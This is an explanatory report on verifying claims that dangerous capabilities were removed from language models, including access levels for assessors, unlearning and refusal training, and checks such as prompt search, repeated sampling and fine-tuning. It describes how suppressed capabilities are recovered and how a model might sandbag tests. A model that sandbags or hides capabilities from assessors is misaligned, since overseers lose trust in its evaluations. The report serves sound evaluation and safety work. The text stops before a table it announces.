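# How much access to an AI model is needed to verify that a capability has been removed

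## Removed, suppressed or withheld: the terms and the kinds of access

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, some of which is about biological weapons, chemical weapons or breaking into computers. Developers and outside bodies therefore run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with such work. When a model does badly on one of these tests, its developer may say that it has removed the capability. An assessor, a person or body outside the developer that tests the model and reports on it, then has to find out whether the capability is gone or the model just fails to show it. How well the assessor can do this depends heavily on access, meaning what the developer lets the assessor do with the model, from typing in questions to working directly with the stored numbers that make it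 up.

### Five ways to fail a test

Suppose a customer phones a locksmith's shop to ask how to open a certain make of safe without the key, and the employee who answers gives no useful reply. He may never have learned how, or he may have learned and then gone through retraining that overwrote the method, so that what he now describes is wrong. He may know the method but have orders from the owner to decline. He may start to explain before the owner, who is listening in, cuts the line. Or he may suspect that the caller is an inspector and pretend not to know. The caller can recognise a refusal or a cut line, but may not be able to tell from the call whether the employee never learned the method, forgot it or is pretending.

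A model may fail to show a capability for several reasons. The developer may have kept the material out of the training text, so that the model never learned it. The developer may have applied unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model lose particular knowledge or skills, or may have trained the model to refuse. The developer may also have put a separate program, usually called a filter or classifier, between the model and the user to block certain questions or answers, which leaves the model unchanged. Finally, the model may do worse in a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) notes that assessors face a difficulty because a model that hides an answer and a model that never had it can produce the same wrong output.

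Researchers agree most about refusal training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes it as discouraging a model from using a capability on common inputs while leaving the capability itself intact, so a cleverly worded prompt or a little retraining can bring it out. Unlearning is disputed because it is meant to remove the capability itself.

### What a model consists of

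A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model might handle "computation" as "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). Given some text, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. It converts these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. If only two tokens were possible, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. A sampling algorithm then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. A chatbot user sees only the chosen tokens. Below, "token probabilities" means either the probabilities or the logits.

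The weights are the stored numbers, often many billions of them, that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can run, inspect and alter the model. Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way from an input to an output. They change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients. A loss function measures the model's error, and the gradient is a measure of how a small change in each weight would raise or lower that error. The training program nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats this many times. Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to a finished model with new, chosen data. A developer can offer it to outsiders through a fine-tuning endpoint, a service that retrains the model on their data while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

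Much fine-tuning uses a variant called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are large rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA leaves the original table unchanged and trains two thin ones, whose product it adds to the original. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 16, the two thin tables have about 131,000 numbers in total, less than one per cent as many. Retraining therefore needs fewer computing resources, but the changes it can make are also more limited.

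### Removal as a question of cost

In this report, a capability has been removed if restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. A capability has been suppressed if the model does not show it in ordinary use but can regain it with far less effort than learning it afresh would take. Similarly, a locksmith's employee who once knew a method may need an afternoon with the manual to recover it, while a newcomer of equal general skill might need weeks to learn it.

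An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why the definition refers to cost and not to what the model writes. They trained a small, 100-million-weight model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. The second was the never-taught comparison model, which they call an oracle. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's token probabilities on text in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. Anyone reading the outputs would have concluded that the Korean was gone. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle did. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to copy the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle itself. The researchers found the same pattern with multiplication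 and division. These are small models and harmless skills, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a frontier model. Even there, though, near-perfect agreement in outputs would not rule out a large difference in what the weights still hold.

The same researchers also showed that a developer can stop anywhere between suppression and removal. Their method suppresses a capability, damages the suppressed model by mixing random noise into its weights, and then repairs the damage by training the model to imitate the suppressed version. The mixture is (1 − α) times the suppressed weights plus α times scaled noise, so an α of zero leaves the weights unchanged and an α of one, with the noise at full scale, replaces them entirely. More damage takes more computing power to repair and makes the capability harder to relearn. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance to relearning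 of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power. No natural point on that scale separates suppression from removal, so an assessor has to state how closely a model must resemble one that was never taught the capability for it to count as removed.

How thoroughly a capability must be removed depends partly on whom the developer wants to keep out. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks unlearning by level. At the lowest level, behavioural suppression, the model does not reveal the knowledge under standard prompts, which is a defence against people who can only send it text. At the next level, the knowledge inside the model is weakened, which hinders but does not stop attackers with partial access to the internals.

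A developer's claim may also rest on other definitions. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the weights stay fixed, and accepts that light fine-tuning may still restore some of it. The bilingual model above could well pass that test, though it would fail the one based on cost. By contrast, *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", defines unlearning as approximate equivalence to a model retrained without the material, and requires that any useful skill the material taught disappear too. For a dangerous capability, the cost definition seems the most useful of these, since the worry is what someone could get the model to do with a modest budget. An assessor who hears "removed" should still ask which definition the developer is using.

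### The names for access, and why they slip

Bucknall and Trager classified access by what researchers do with models, drawing on 66 safety papers and interviews with 12 researchers. They sorted the forms of access into five groups. Sampling covers getting outputs, seeing token probabilities and choosing the sampling algorithm. Fine-tuning covers ordinary retraining on examples, retraining with the researcher's own loss function, and reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards. Inspecting means reading weights, activations or gradients, and modifying means changing the model's internals in place. The fifth group, "meta", covers training data, snapshots from earlier in training, families of related models and general information about the model. The list is long because some functions can be provided without others that they might seem to require. For example, a researcher can switch off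 part of a network without seeing the values in it, or train a probe, a small program that predicts some property from activations, without viewing the activations themselves.

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from software testing and computer security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses them to describe the access auditors get to an AI model. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. The paper adds two more categories. "De facto white-box" access lets an auditor run any procedure on the model indirectly, but not copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, data and the developer's internal findings.

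Two years later, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) set out three access levels, each covering model access, information and time. Access Level 1 (AL1) is labelled black-box, but it gives the assessor the model's raw chain of thought (the working that many models write out before they answer), snapshots from training, a "helpful-only" version without refusal training, and the ability to switch off the filters. In this report, a reduced-safeguard version is one supplied for testing without refusal training, filters or both. It addresses two of the five explanations for a failed test without requiring access to the model's internals. AL2 adds token probabilities, the filters' responses, control over sampling, and fine-tuning on the assessor's own data. AL3 adds full access to activations, gradients, logits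 and the filters, as well as fine-tuning with a custom loss function. The first two levels allow at least 20 business days for the work, and AL3 allows more than 20.

Within months, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reused the labels AL1 to AL3 but changed what they covered. The paper, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, moved raw chain of thought and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation) up to AL2, alongside the logits.

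| Function | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | no category given | black-box, AL1 | AL2 |
| System prompt | no category given | AL1 | AL2 |
| Token probabilities | grey-box | grey-box; log-probabilities at AL2, full logits at AL3 | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning on own data | white-box or de facto white-box | grey-box, AL2 | AL2 |
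| Viewing activations | grey-box by definition, but techniques that use them need at least de facto white-box | grey-box in the taxonomy, AL3 in the levels | some at AL2, all at AL3 |
| Reading the weights | white-box | not listed at any level | AL3 |

These disagreements can cause practical problems. A developer could in good faith promise grey-box access, meaning token probabilities, to an assessor whose plan depends entirely on fine-tuning. An assessor at AL3 could expect to read the weights and find that the developer had followed the list that omits them. Definitions can conflict even within one paper. Charnock and colleagues class viewing activations as grey-box and call AL2 grey-box access, but leave activations out of AL2.

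They offer the levels as a starting point for communication and expect to revise them, and policymakers do need some shorthand. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024), which argues for treating model access as its own field of governance, had already called the existing taxonomies provisional. It also warned against picturing access as a single spectrum, because opening one more component does not make every use of the model easier by the same amount. An access agreement should therefore name functions instead of colours. It should specify the model version, what comes back with each answer, whether the assessor may retrain the model and on what data, and which internals the assessor may read or change. Later sections cover which check needs which function and what each exposes the developer to.

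### What a result can prove

Test results give a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that correctly translates a Korean newspaper can translate Korean, but a failure shows only that the model failed in that test, with those prompts and that much effort. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats this as a fundamental limit, since the model may later succeed with more training, better tools around it or a new way of using it.

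The gap can be large, and its size depends on elicitation, which means any method of drawing out a model's best performance, from better prompts to retraining. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version on certain multi-step tasks. On this view, a capability claim that does not explain the elicitation describes a test configuration rather than a model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish capability results as lower bounds and state the conditions under which they got them.

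Sandbagging makes the problem worse because more effort of the same kind may not help. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that a sufficiently able model can behave exactly as a model without the ability would, so a safety argument that relies on behaviour alone must assume that the model cooperates.

Success in a test also needs careful interpretation. Blind guessing earns 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test with four options, and *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that benchmarks can overstate real ability when training comes to resemble them. One success also reveals little about how often the model would succeed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two hypotheses about a model, one with a harmful-output rate half that of the other. If the higher rate is one in a thousand, 100 trials with no harmful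 outputs multiply the odds on the safer hypothesis by only about 1.05, while exactly one harmful output in 100 trials multiplies the odds on the riskier one by about 1.9, so neither result settles which rate is correct.

The same asymmetry applies to the definition of removal. If an assessor restores a capability with an hour of fine-tuning, no later test can change the finding that restoring it takes an hour or less. But if the assessor tries for a week and fails, someone with a better method may still do it in an hour. Lee and colleagues guarded against this in part by retraining each model at several learning rates and keeping the attack that recovered the most. Even so, any measurement of the effort needed to restore a capability reflects only the easiest method that somebody has tried.

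## Turning a claim of removal into checks, and the access each check needs

Developers rarely word a removal claim precisely enough to test. On the first day of an assessment, the assessor can turn the claim into a plan in four steps: write down what the developer claims, identify who might try to restore the capability, set the comparison and the amount of effort, and choose the checks. The checks come last because each needs a particular kind of access, and the first three steps determine which kinds are worth requesting.

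The example here is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of its model Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic wrote that the model's cyber capabilities were less advanced than those of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model whose release it had limited. It added that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning that it tried to lower the model's hacking skill while sparing its other skills. The announcement gave no method or measure of success. The Decoder, a technology news site, covered the release under the heading "Anthropic deliberately throttles cyber capabilities", which is a stronger claim than Anthropic's.

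### Step one: write down what the developer claims

The developer may have trained the model to refuse, put a filter in front of it, used unlearning, or kept the material out of training. If the developer relies on refusals or a filter, a version of the model with reduced safeguards should show the capability. If unlearning succeeded, or if the model never learned the material, that version should not show the capability either, and fine-tuning should teach it the material no faster than it would teach a comparison model that was never trained on it.

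Anthropic's announcement combined two of these claims, since it also said that Opus 4.7 would ship with safeguards that detect and block high-risk cyber requests. Anyone testing the ordinary product would measure the training and the safeguards together. Anthropic later published results with and without the safeguards in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the document describing that model's tests and safeguards). On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known weakness in real software from a short description, Opus 4.7 solved 73.1 per cent at the first attempt with the safeguards off and 7.1 per cent with them on. An assessor who had only the ordinary product might have attributed the 7.1 per cent score to the training, although the safeguards accounted for the difference.

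The assessor should also follow up on the word "experimented" by asking which method Anthropic used, at what stage of training, on what material, and whether the released weights went through it. A developer can truthfully report an experiment that had little effect on the model it released.

A claim about what a model was never taught also needs careful wording. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it had not deliberately trained the model on cybersecurity tasks and that any such skill probably came from general improvement. Even so, Opus 5 produced 131 full working exploits in 250 trials on a test built around flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran early snapshots of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5, Anthropic's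 stronger model, of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once inside them. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 generally did worse than Mythos 5.

Anthropic did not present its statement about Opus 5 as a claim of removal, and nothing in these results contradicts it. But the results do show that a model can learn a capability its developer did not train for. Hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, so a developer can leave out every cybersecurity exercise and still get a model that writes exploits. Specific facts about a pathogen may be easier to keep out. The assessor should therefore record what the developer left out, and treat the absence of the capability as a separate claim that needs testing.

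### Step two: name who could restore the capability, and with what

An ordinary user can send text and read the replies. Some customers can do more. Anthropic lets security professionals apply for exemptions from its cyber blocks, so a claim that depends on the filter does not cover the people Anthropic approves. A customer with a fine-tuning endpoint can retrain the model. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them after an open release, can do anything with them that the developer can. They can also avoid the filter by running the model on their own machines.

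A developer that offers a model only as a service can easily leave theft off the list. But Anthropic names security controls against weight theft among its protections for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so its safety case depends partly on keeping the weights secret. An assessor can ask any developer whether its claim of removal also depends on keeping the weights secret. If it does, the written claim should include that condition.

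As a starting rule, the assessor needs at least the functions that the best-equipped person on the list would have. Charnock and colleagues instead suggest three levels of access. The lowest might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, the middle a significant jump in capability, and the highest a step-change or a release decision that depends on the result. That makes sense for evaluations in general, but for a claim of removal, who will hold the weights seems to matter more. If a developer plans to publish the weights of even a minor update, someone should try retraining the model first.

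### Step three: fix the comparison and the recovery budget

An assessor needs something to compare a test score with. Comparing it with the model's score before removal shows how much of the capability the method removed. A second comparison, with a model that was never taught the capability, helps show whether the test brought back old knowledge or taught the model something new.

With the first of these, the assessor can calculate the recovered share, which is the part of the lost score that a test wins back:

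recovered share = (score after the test − score after removal) ÷ (original score − score after removal)

Suppose a model scored 70 on a biology exam before unlearning and 30 after it, and a day of fine-tuning raises its score to 60. It has recovered 30 of the 40 points it had lost, or 75 per cent. Giving the same fine-tuning to a model that was never taught the material can help show whether the knowledge was suppressed or newly taught. If that model also starts at 30 and reaches 58, the fine-tuning data probably taught most of the answers afresh. If it reaches only 35, most of the knowledge was probably still in the unlearned model.

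Opus 4.7 shows why the recovered share depends on choosing the right model as the "original". *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's blog post on the model's system card, reports that Opus 4.7 scored 73 per cent on CyberGym, against 74 per cent for its predecessor Opus 4.6 and 83 per cent for Mythos Preview. If an assessor used Opus 4.6 as the original, the formula's denominator would be one percentage point, and the recovered share would be meaningless.

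To find out what the training to reduce cyber skill did, an assessor would need a snapshot of Opus 4.7 from just before it, or a sister model that went through everything else. Opus 4.6 is a poor substitute because it differs from Opus 4.7 in many other ways. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 scored 80.6 per cent on a test of reasoning about documents, up from 57.1 per cent for Opus 4.6. Cyber skill might have risen as well if Anthropic had left it alone, in which case a flat CyberGym score would be a sign that the reduction worked. Or the training may have done very little, and CyberGym scores had simply levelled off. The Firefox test makes the comparison harder to interpret. thezvi reports that the share of partial successes rose from 22.8 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 45.2 per cent for Opus 4.7, though Anthropic's later card gives 35.2 per cent for partial success or better. UK AISI also assessed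 Opus 4.7, but thezvi describes the outcome only as "as expected".

The recovery budget is how much effort the assessor will put into trying to restore the capability. It should cover the number of prompts and samples, the amount of training data, the computing time, and the skill and hours of the staff. Small changes in effort can change a score. On ExploitBench, a test that awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working exploit, Opus 5 averaged 9.62 points when it worked without interruption and 10.14 when the test program prompted it to continue after it stopped early. UK AISI gave Opus 5 up to 100 million tokens per attempt and noted that a higher limit would probably have improved the results.

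The assessor should set the budget before seeing any results, so that neither side can claim afterwards that it was too small or unreasonably large. For fine-tuning, a series of budgets is more useful than a single one, because this report defines removal by how much it costs to restore the capability. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 steps of fine-tuning or fewer could undo leading unlearning methods, so the series should start very small. Its upper end depends on step two, since a curious customer might spend a few hundred dollars, while a government that had stolen the weights could spend millions.

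### Step four: choose the checks

The table below lists ten checks and the least access each needs. A positive result means the check found the capability or a trace of it. For the comparison of checkpoints (snapshots of the model saved at different points in training), it means the earlier checkpoint did better. Layers are the successive stages of computation inside the model.

| Check | Least access needed | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
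|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text in and out | The model has the capability, and others with the same access could use it | These prompts failed; refusal, a filter, sandbagging and real absence all remain possible |
| Sampling many times | Text in and out, with a large allowance of queries | The model succeeds at least sometimes, and roughly how often | Success on these prompts is rare: no success in 300 independent tries suggests a rate below about 1 per cent |
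| Reading token probabilities | Probabilities for answers that the assessor chooses | The model favours correct answers more than chance would explain, even if it never writes them | These questions left no visible trace in the probabilities |
| Prompt search guided by probabilities | Token probabilities over many queries | Some text draws the capability out, and a user could send that text | This search found no such text |
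| Prompt search guided by gradients | Gradients, from the weights or from a service that computes them | Some text draws the capability out, and a user could send that text | This search found no such text, though another might |
| Short fine-tuning | An endpoint that accepts the assessor's data, and queries to the retrained model | The capability is cheap to obtain; if a never-taught model learns much more slowly, the developer had only suppressed it | This data and these settings did not restore it within the budget |
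| Long fine-tuning | The same endpoint with a larger budget, and a never-taught model for comparison | The capability is obtainable at this cost; if the never-taught model learns as fast, the result supports removal | The model resisted this budget; a larger one or a better method might succeed |
| Probes on activations | Activations from chosen layers, or a service that trains the probe | Information related to the capability is still inside, though the model may be unable to use it | This probe found nothing in the layers it covered |
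| Altering activations | A way to change activations while the model runs | If the capability appears, the weights still hold it | These changes did not bring it out |
| Comparing checkpoints | Queries to the versions before and after removal; activations or weights of both to compare internals | Something in the training between the two versions reduced the capability | This test detected no reduction |

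For most of these checks, the assessor should ask for a version of the model with reduced safeguards, so that a refusal or a filter isn't mistaken for a missing capability.

A check that acts only on a model's input text can still require access to the model's internals. Che and colleagues sort their tests by whether they act on the input text, the activations or the weights. A prompt search guided by gradients belongs in the first group because it produces only text. The assessor adds a string of arbitrary tokens to a question and computes how swapping each token would change the model's loss on the desired answer. A program tries the most promising swaps, keeps the best and repeats. Anyone could paste the finished string, which may look like gibberish, into a chat window, but finding it requires gradients from inside the model. A search guided by probabilities needs only the likelihood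 of the desired answer after each candidate prompt.

An assessor can also change a model's weights without seeing them, by fine-tuning it through an endpoint. A developer who rules out "weight-level tests" might therefore be refusing fine-tuning access that it already sells to customers. An assessor who asks only for "text-level tests" might give up the most thorough way to search for dangerous prompts, which requires access to the weights.

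As a further precaution, Che and colleagues searched for prompt strings that worked across many questions, because a string tuned to a single question may just force the model to give a particular answer. An assessor should do the same, or a positive result may reflect the answer supplied to the search program rather than knowledge left in the model.

Checks on a model's internals also vary in how much access they need. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes several that need information from only some layers. One uses steering vectors, which are fixed sets of numbers that the assessor adds to the activations to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. The paper puts this kind of work in the grey range, along with comparisons of a model before and after fine-tuning. A developer unwilling to give access to the whole model might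 give access to a few layers, which would still allow some of the checks near the bottom of the table.

### Is deep access always needed?

There is a good case that access to a model's internals is often unnecessary. An assessor who finds the capability in the model's outputs already knows it hasn't been removed. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1 per cent when Anthropic gave it tasks with the safeguards off, which was enough to show that the released model could still reproduce most of the weaknesses in the test, whatever effect the training had had.

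Shallow access may also be enough after a negative result, provided that the developer offers the model only through a filtered text interface and keeps the weights secure. The relevant question is then what a user could get out of the model by writing to it. An assessor with a reduced-safeguard version has an advantage over that user because they don't have to get past the refusals or the filter. If skilled people with good tools and a generous budget still can't get useful help from that version, an ordinary user probably won't get it from the guarded one. This wouldn't show that the developer removed anything, but the assessor may not need to show that to answer the question.

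Che and colleagues argue for testing a model by changing its activations or weights, even if users can reach it only through text, because nobody can try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power of 100 possible strings of just 20 tokens. The researchers compare their approach to structural engineering, where a building has to withstand loads well above those it will carry in use. In their experiments, the success of attacks that changed activations or weights tended to predict the success of attacks that used only text. Fine-tuning usually brought back more of the removed capability than the best text attack did, and altering the model took less computation than the best prompt searches. A short fine-tuning run could therefore warn evaluators, with little computation, that prompts nobody has found yet might bring the capability back.

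That evidence is limited because the unlearning experiments all used versions of one fairly small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used well-known prompt attacks as a proxy for ones not yet invented. The warning may also be too severe, because a model that regains a capability after retraining may never show it in response to text. A developer who gives users only text access could reasonably object to failing on that basis. For such a model, easy recovery through fine-tuning seems a good reason to search harder for prompts that restore the capability, but it does not prove that one exists.

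There are two other reasons to favour deeper access. First, a model can still sandbag after its safeguards are removed. Second, its deployment can change. Tlaie and Farrell point out that a model's behaviour depends on how its provider sets it up, while an assessor who can examine the internals may detect a harmful capability whatever the setup. If the developer adds a fine-tuning endpoint a year later, a finding based on text tests may no longer apply.

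Shallow access is not enough once other people may hold the weights. They can retrain the model for as long as their budget allows, so the assessor has to measure how much retraining it would take to restore the capability, and prompting cannot measure that. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3, but Che and colleagues note that its published accounts of safety testing for these models do not report any attacks that altered them. Checking such a model requires at least fine-tuning access, and full weights are better because a fine-tuning endpoint may limit the data, method or length of training. The assessor should also finish before the release, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

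## Checks on outputs alone: text and token probabilities

Anyone with an account can run the simplest checks on a removal claim by asking the model questions and marking its answers. Correct, specific answers on the supposedly missing subject show that the capability is still there. Poor answers are weak evidence of removal unless the assessor has asked many times, in different ways, and knows which version of the model is answering. If the developer also returns token probabilities, the assessor can look for correct answers that the model almost never writes.

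### Varying the question

Unlearning usually trains the model on a fixed list of questions or documents, called the forget set. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, argue that this can suppress particular answers while leaving the model able to give the same information in other words. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind in a model that had gone through an unlearning method called SimNPO. The model scored 0.999 on Forget Quality, where a score near 1 means that a statistical test finds no difference from a model trained without the material. But when it was asked 40 questions about that material through eight sets of reworded prompts, on average 74.7 per cent of its responses gave away part of the answer. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 1, and anything above the low threshold of 0.2 counted, so some of these successes may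 have been partial answers or lucky guesses.

*Position* lists multilingual questions among the simple changes that often bring back supposedly forgotten content. A developer may have used only English text for unlearning, while the model can express the same knowledge in many languages. However, failure to answer a question in Swahili is little evidence that the knowledge is gone unless the model can answer equally difficult harmless questions in Swahili.

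An assessor can also put a few example questions with good answers in the prompt before the real question. This helps when the model has the knowledge but misjudges the kind of answer the assessor wants. The examples must not contain the knowledge being tested, or the model may copy it. To test knowledge of one pathogen, for instance, an assessor could use examples about harmless organisms.

Some skills appear only when the model has tools. A model may fail to find a flaw in a program by reading it, but succeed once it can run the program, read the error messages and try again. Tools also complicate a removal claim, because a model with web search can look up information its weights lack. The assessor should run the task with and without search, and give the same tools to a comparison model that was never taught the capability. If both models succeed only with search, the developer's claim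 about the weights may still be true, but users can get the dangerous help through search.

### Which version is answering

Suppose a model answers 5 of 100 hard biology questions correctly when the assessor uses the ordinary product. It answers 20 with the filters off, and 70 with the refusal training removed as well. The filters account for 15 of the missing answers and the refusal training for 50. Even without either, the model could not or would not answer the remaining 30 correctly. If it scored 72 under the same conditions before the developer's unlearning, the unlearning had almost no effect.

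| What the assessor tests | What it can separate | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed system | Help that customers can get from help that they can't | Filter, refusal, inability or sandbagging |
| Same model, filters off | Blocking by the filter from everything else | Refusal, inability or sandbagging |
| Reduced-safeguard version with neither filters nor refusal training | Refusal from the remaining causes | Inability, suppression by unlearning, or sandbagging |
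| Reduced-safeguard version with raw chain of thought | A failed attempt from an answer that the model worked out and held back | Sandbagging that leaves no trace in the written reasoning |

If the model works out a correct method in its raw chain of thought and then gives a vague answer, that suggests withholding. If it tries several methods and makes basic mistakes in each, inability is more likely. But the written reasoning may not reflect everything that affects the answer, so an innocent-looking chain of thought doesn't rule out sandbagging. Customers also often can't see the full chain of thought. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents how to use Claude from programs written for OpenAI's service, states that this route does not return Claude's thinking and refers users to Anthropic's own interface for features such as summarised thinking. A summary could leave out the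 evidence the assessor needs.

An assessor who receives a reduced-safeguard version should ask how the developer made it. If the developer split it off before the unlearning step, its success is not evidence about whether the removal worked. If the developer made it by retraining the finished model to stop refusing, that retraining may have brought the capability back, since a few steps of fine-tuning can undo some unlearning methods. Success would then show that the capability is easy to restore, but not that the released model would display it. The most useful version has gone through the same removal step as the released model and differs from it only in its safeguards.

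Developers sometimes claim unlearning for a system whose underlying model has not changed. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some methods work only through prompts or token selection, so anyone with the weights can recover the information immediately. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, built a system of this type to handle requests to delete personal data. The original model drafts every answer, and the system compares the draft's probability under that model with its probability under an unlearned copy. If the draft is much more probable under the original model, the system rejects it and generates another with the draft's content words blocked.

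On the deleted material, the system scored about the same as a model retrained without that material. An assessor who could only send text might conclude that the knowledge was gone, even though the original model was still writing the drafts on the developer's server. To avoid this mistake, the assessor needs to know which models and programs help produce a reply.

The version can also change during the assessment. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly in the 20 business days before its release, so the assessor may test a different version from the one the public gets. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a text-only way to check which model is answering. The method asks harmless factual questions at the edge of the model's knowledge and uses the answers it gives repeatedly, including wrong ones, as a fingerprint. In controlled tests, it detected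 all 155 model substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. When applied to 28 services that resell access to models, it found that 7 did not match the model they were supposed to provide. A developer is less likely than a reseller to swap models on an assessor, but taking a fingerprint at the start and end of the assessment takes little effort. It might still miss a small change, such as further unlearning on a single subject.

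### How much finding nothing proves

Suppose the assessor makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p) to the power of 300. For p = 1 per cent, that is about 4.9 per cent, so a model with a success rate of 1 per cent or more would rarely fail every time. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which the chance is exactly 5 per cent:

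upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard formula that gives the same result here and also works when some attempts succeed. A single success in 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 per cent. With no successes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts. Charnock and colleagues note that usage limits on ordinary accounts may prevent evaluators from collecting enough samples.

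The scope of the bound depends on how the assessor chose the prompts. If all 300 attempts used one prompt, the bound applies only to that prompt. If the assessor drew 300 prompts at random from a large pool and tried each once, it applies to the average success rate across the pool. Trying 30 prompts 10 times each does not count as 300 independent attempts, because a prompt that fails once will probably fail again. In the extreme case, where every prompt either always works or never does, the assessor has effectively made only 30 attempts, and the bound is 9.5 per cent.

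None of these figures puts an upper limit on the success rate of the most effective prompt. If 10 prompts in a pool of a million work every time and the rest never do, the average success rate is 1 in 100,000, and an assessor who draws 300 at random has a 99.7 per cent chance of finding none of the 10. Someone who wants the dangerous answer needs only one of them and can share it with others. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) describes behavioural checks as the weakest level of assurance because a model can pass them while traces of the knowledge remain inside it.

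Even for the tested prompts, a bound of 1 per cent may be too high to be reassuring. At that rate, a user who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. How much this matters depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A hacker can run each program the model writes and see whether it works, whereas a novice asking about a laboratory procedure may not be able to tell the one correct answer from 99 plausible wrong ones.

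The upper bound also depends on how reliably the assessor's grader recognises successful answers. If the grader notices only 80 per cent of them, 300 apparent failures give an upper bound of about 1.2 per cent. For answers graded on a scale, Scholten and colleagues offer a second formula, which holds for every possible pass mark at once but gives a much looser bound. If none of 300 answers exceeds a given mark, the upper bound on the chance of exceeding it is still about 7 per cent. An assessor who decides beforehand what counts as a useful answer can use the tighter formula.

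### Repeated sampling after unlearning

Researchers who test unlearning often use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so tends to give the same answer each time. Most commercial services sample instead, so the model sometimes picks less probable tokens. Two settings, temperature and top-p, control how often this happens. The model divides its logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. With logits of 2 and 0, the less likely token has a probability of 0.12 at a temperature of 1, but only 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most-probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. At a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.8, the model would never choose the less likely token, because the other one has a probability of 0.88.

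Scholten and colleagues report that ordinary sampling recovered much of the information that leading unlearning methods had seemed to delete. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how this leakage grows with the number of tries. They generated 200 answers to each question and estimated the expected score of the most revealing answer in a group of k, a measure they call leak@k. When answers are simply right or wrong, this is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. The estimate is 1 minus the fraction of all possible groups of k generated answers that contain only wrong ones. With 2 right answers in 200, the estimated chance of getting at least one right answer in 10 tries is about 10 per cent.

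One of their tests used a model with about a billion weights and TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. A separate program judged whether each response implied the correct answer. The table gives the results with temperature and top-p both set to 1. NPO (negative preference optimisation) trains the model to treat the old answers as undesirable, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of it. RULE-GradDiff, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples the model and adds any leaked answers to the forget set.

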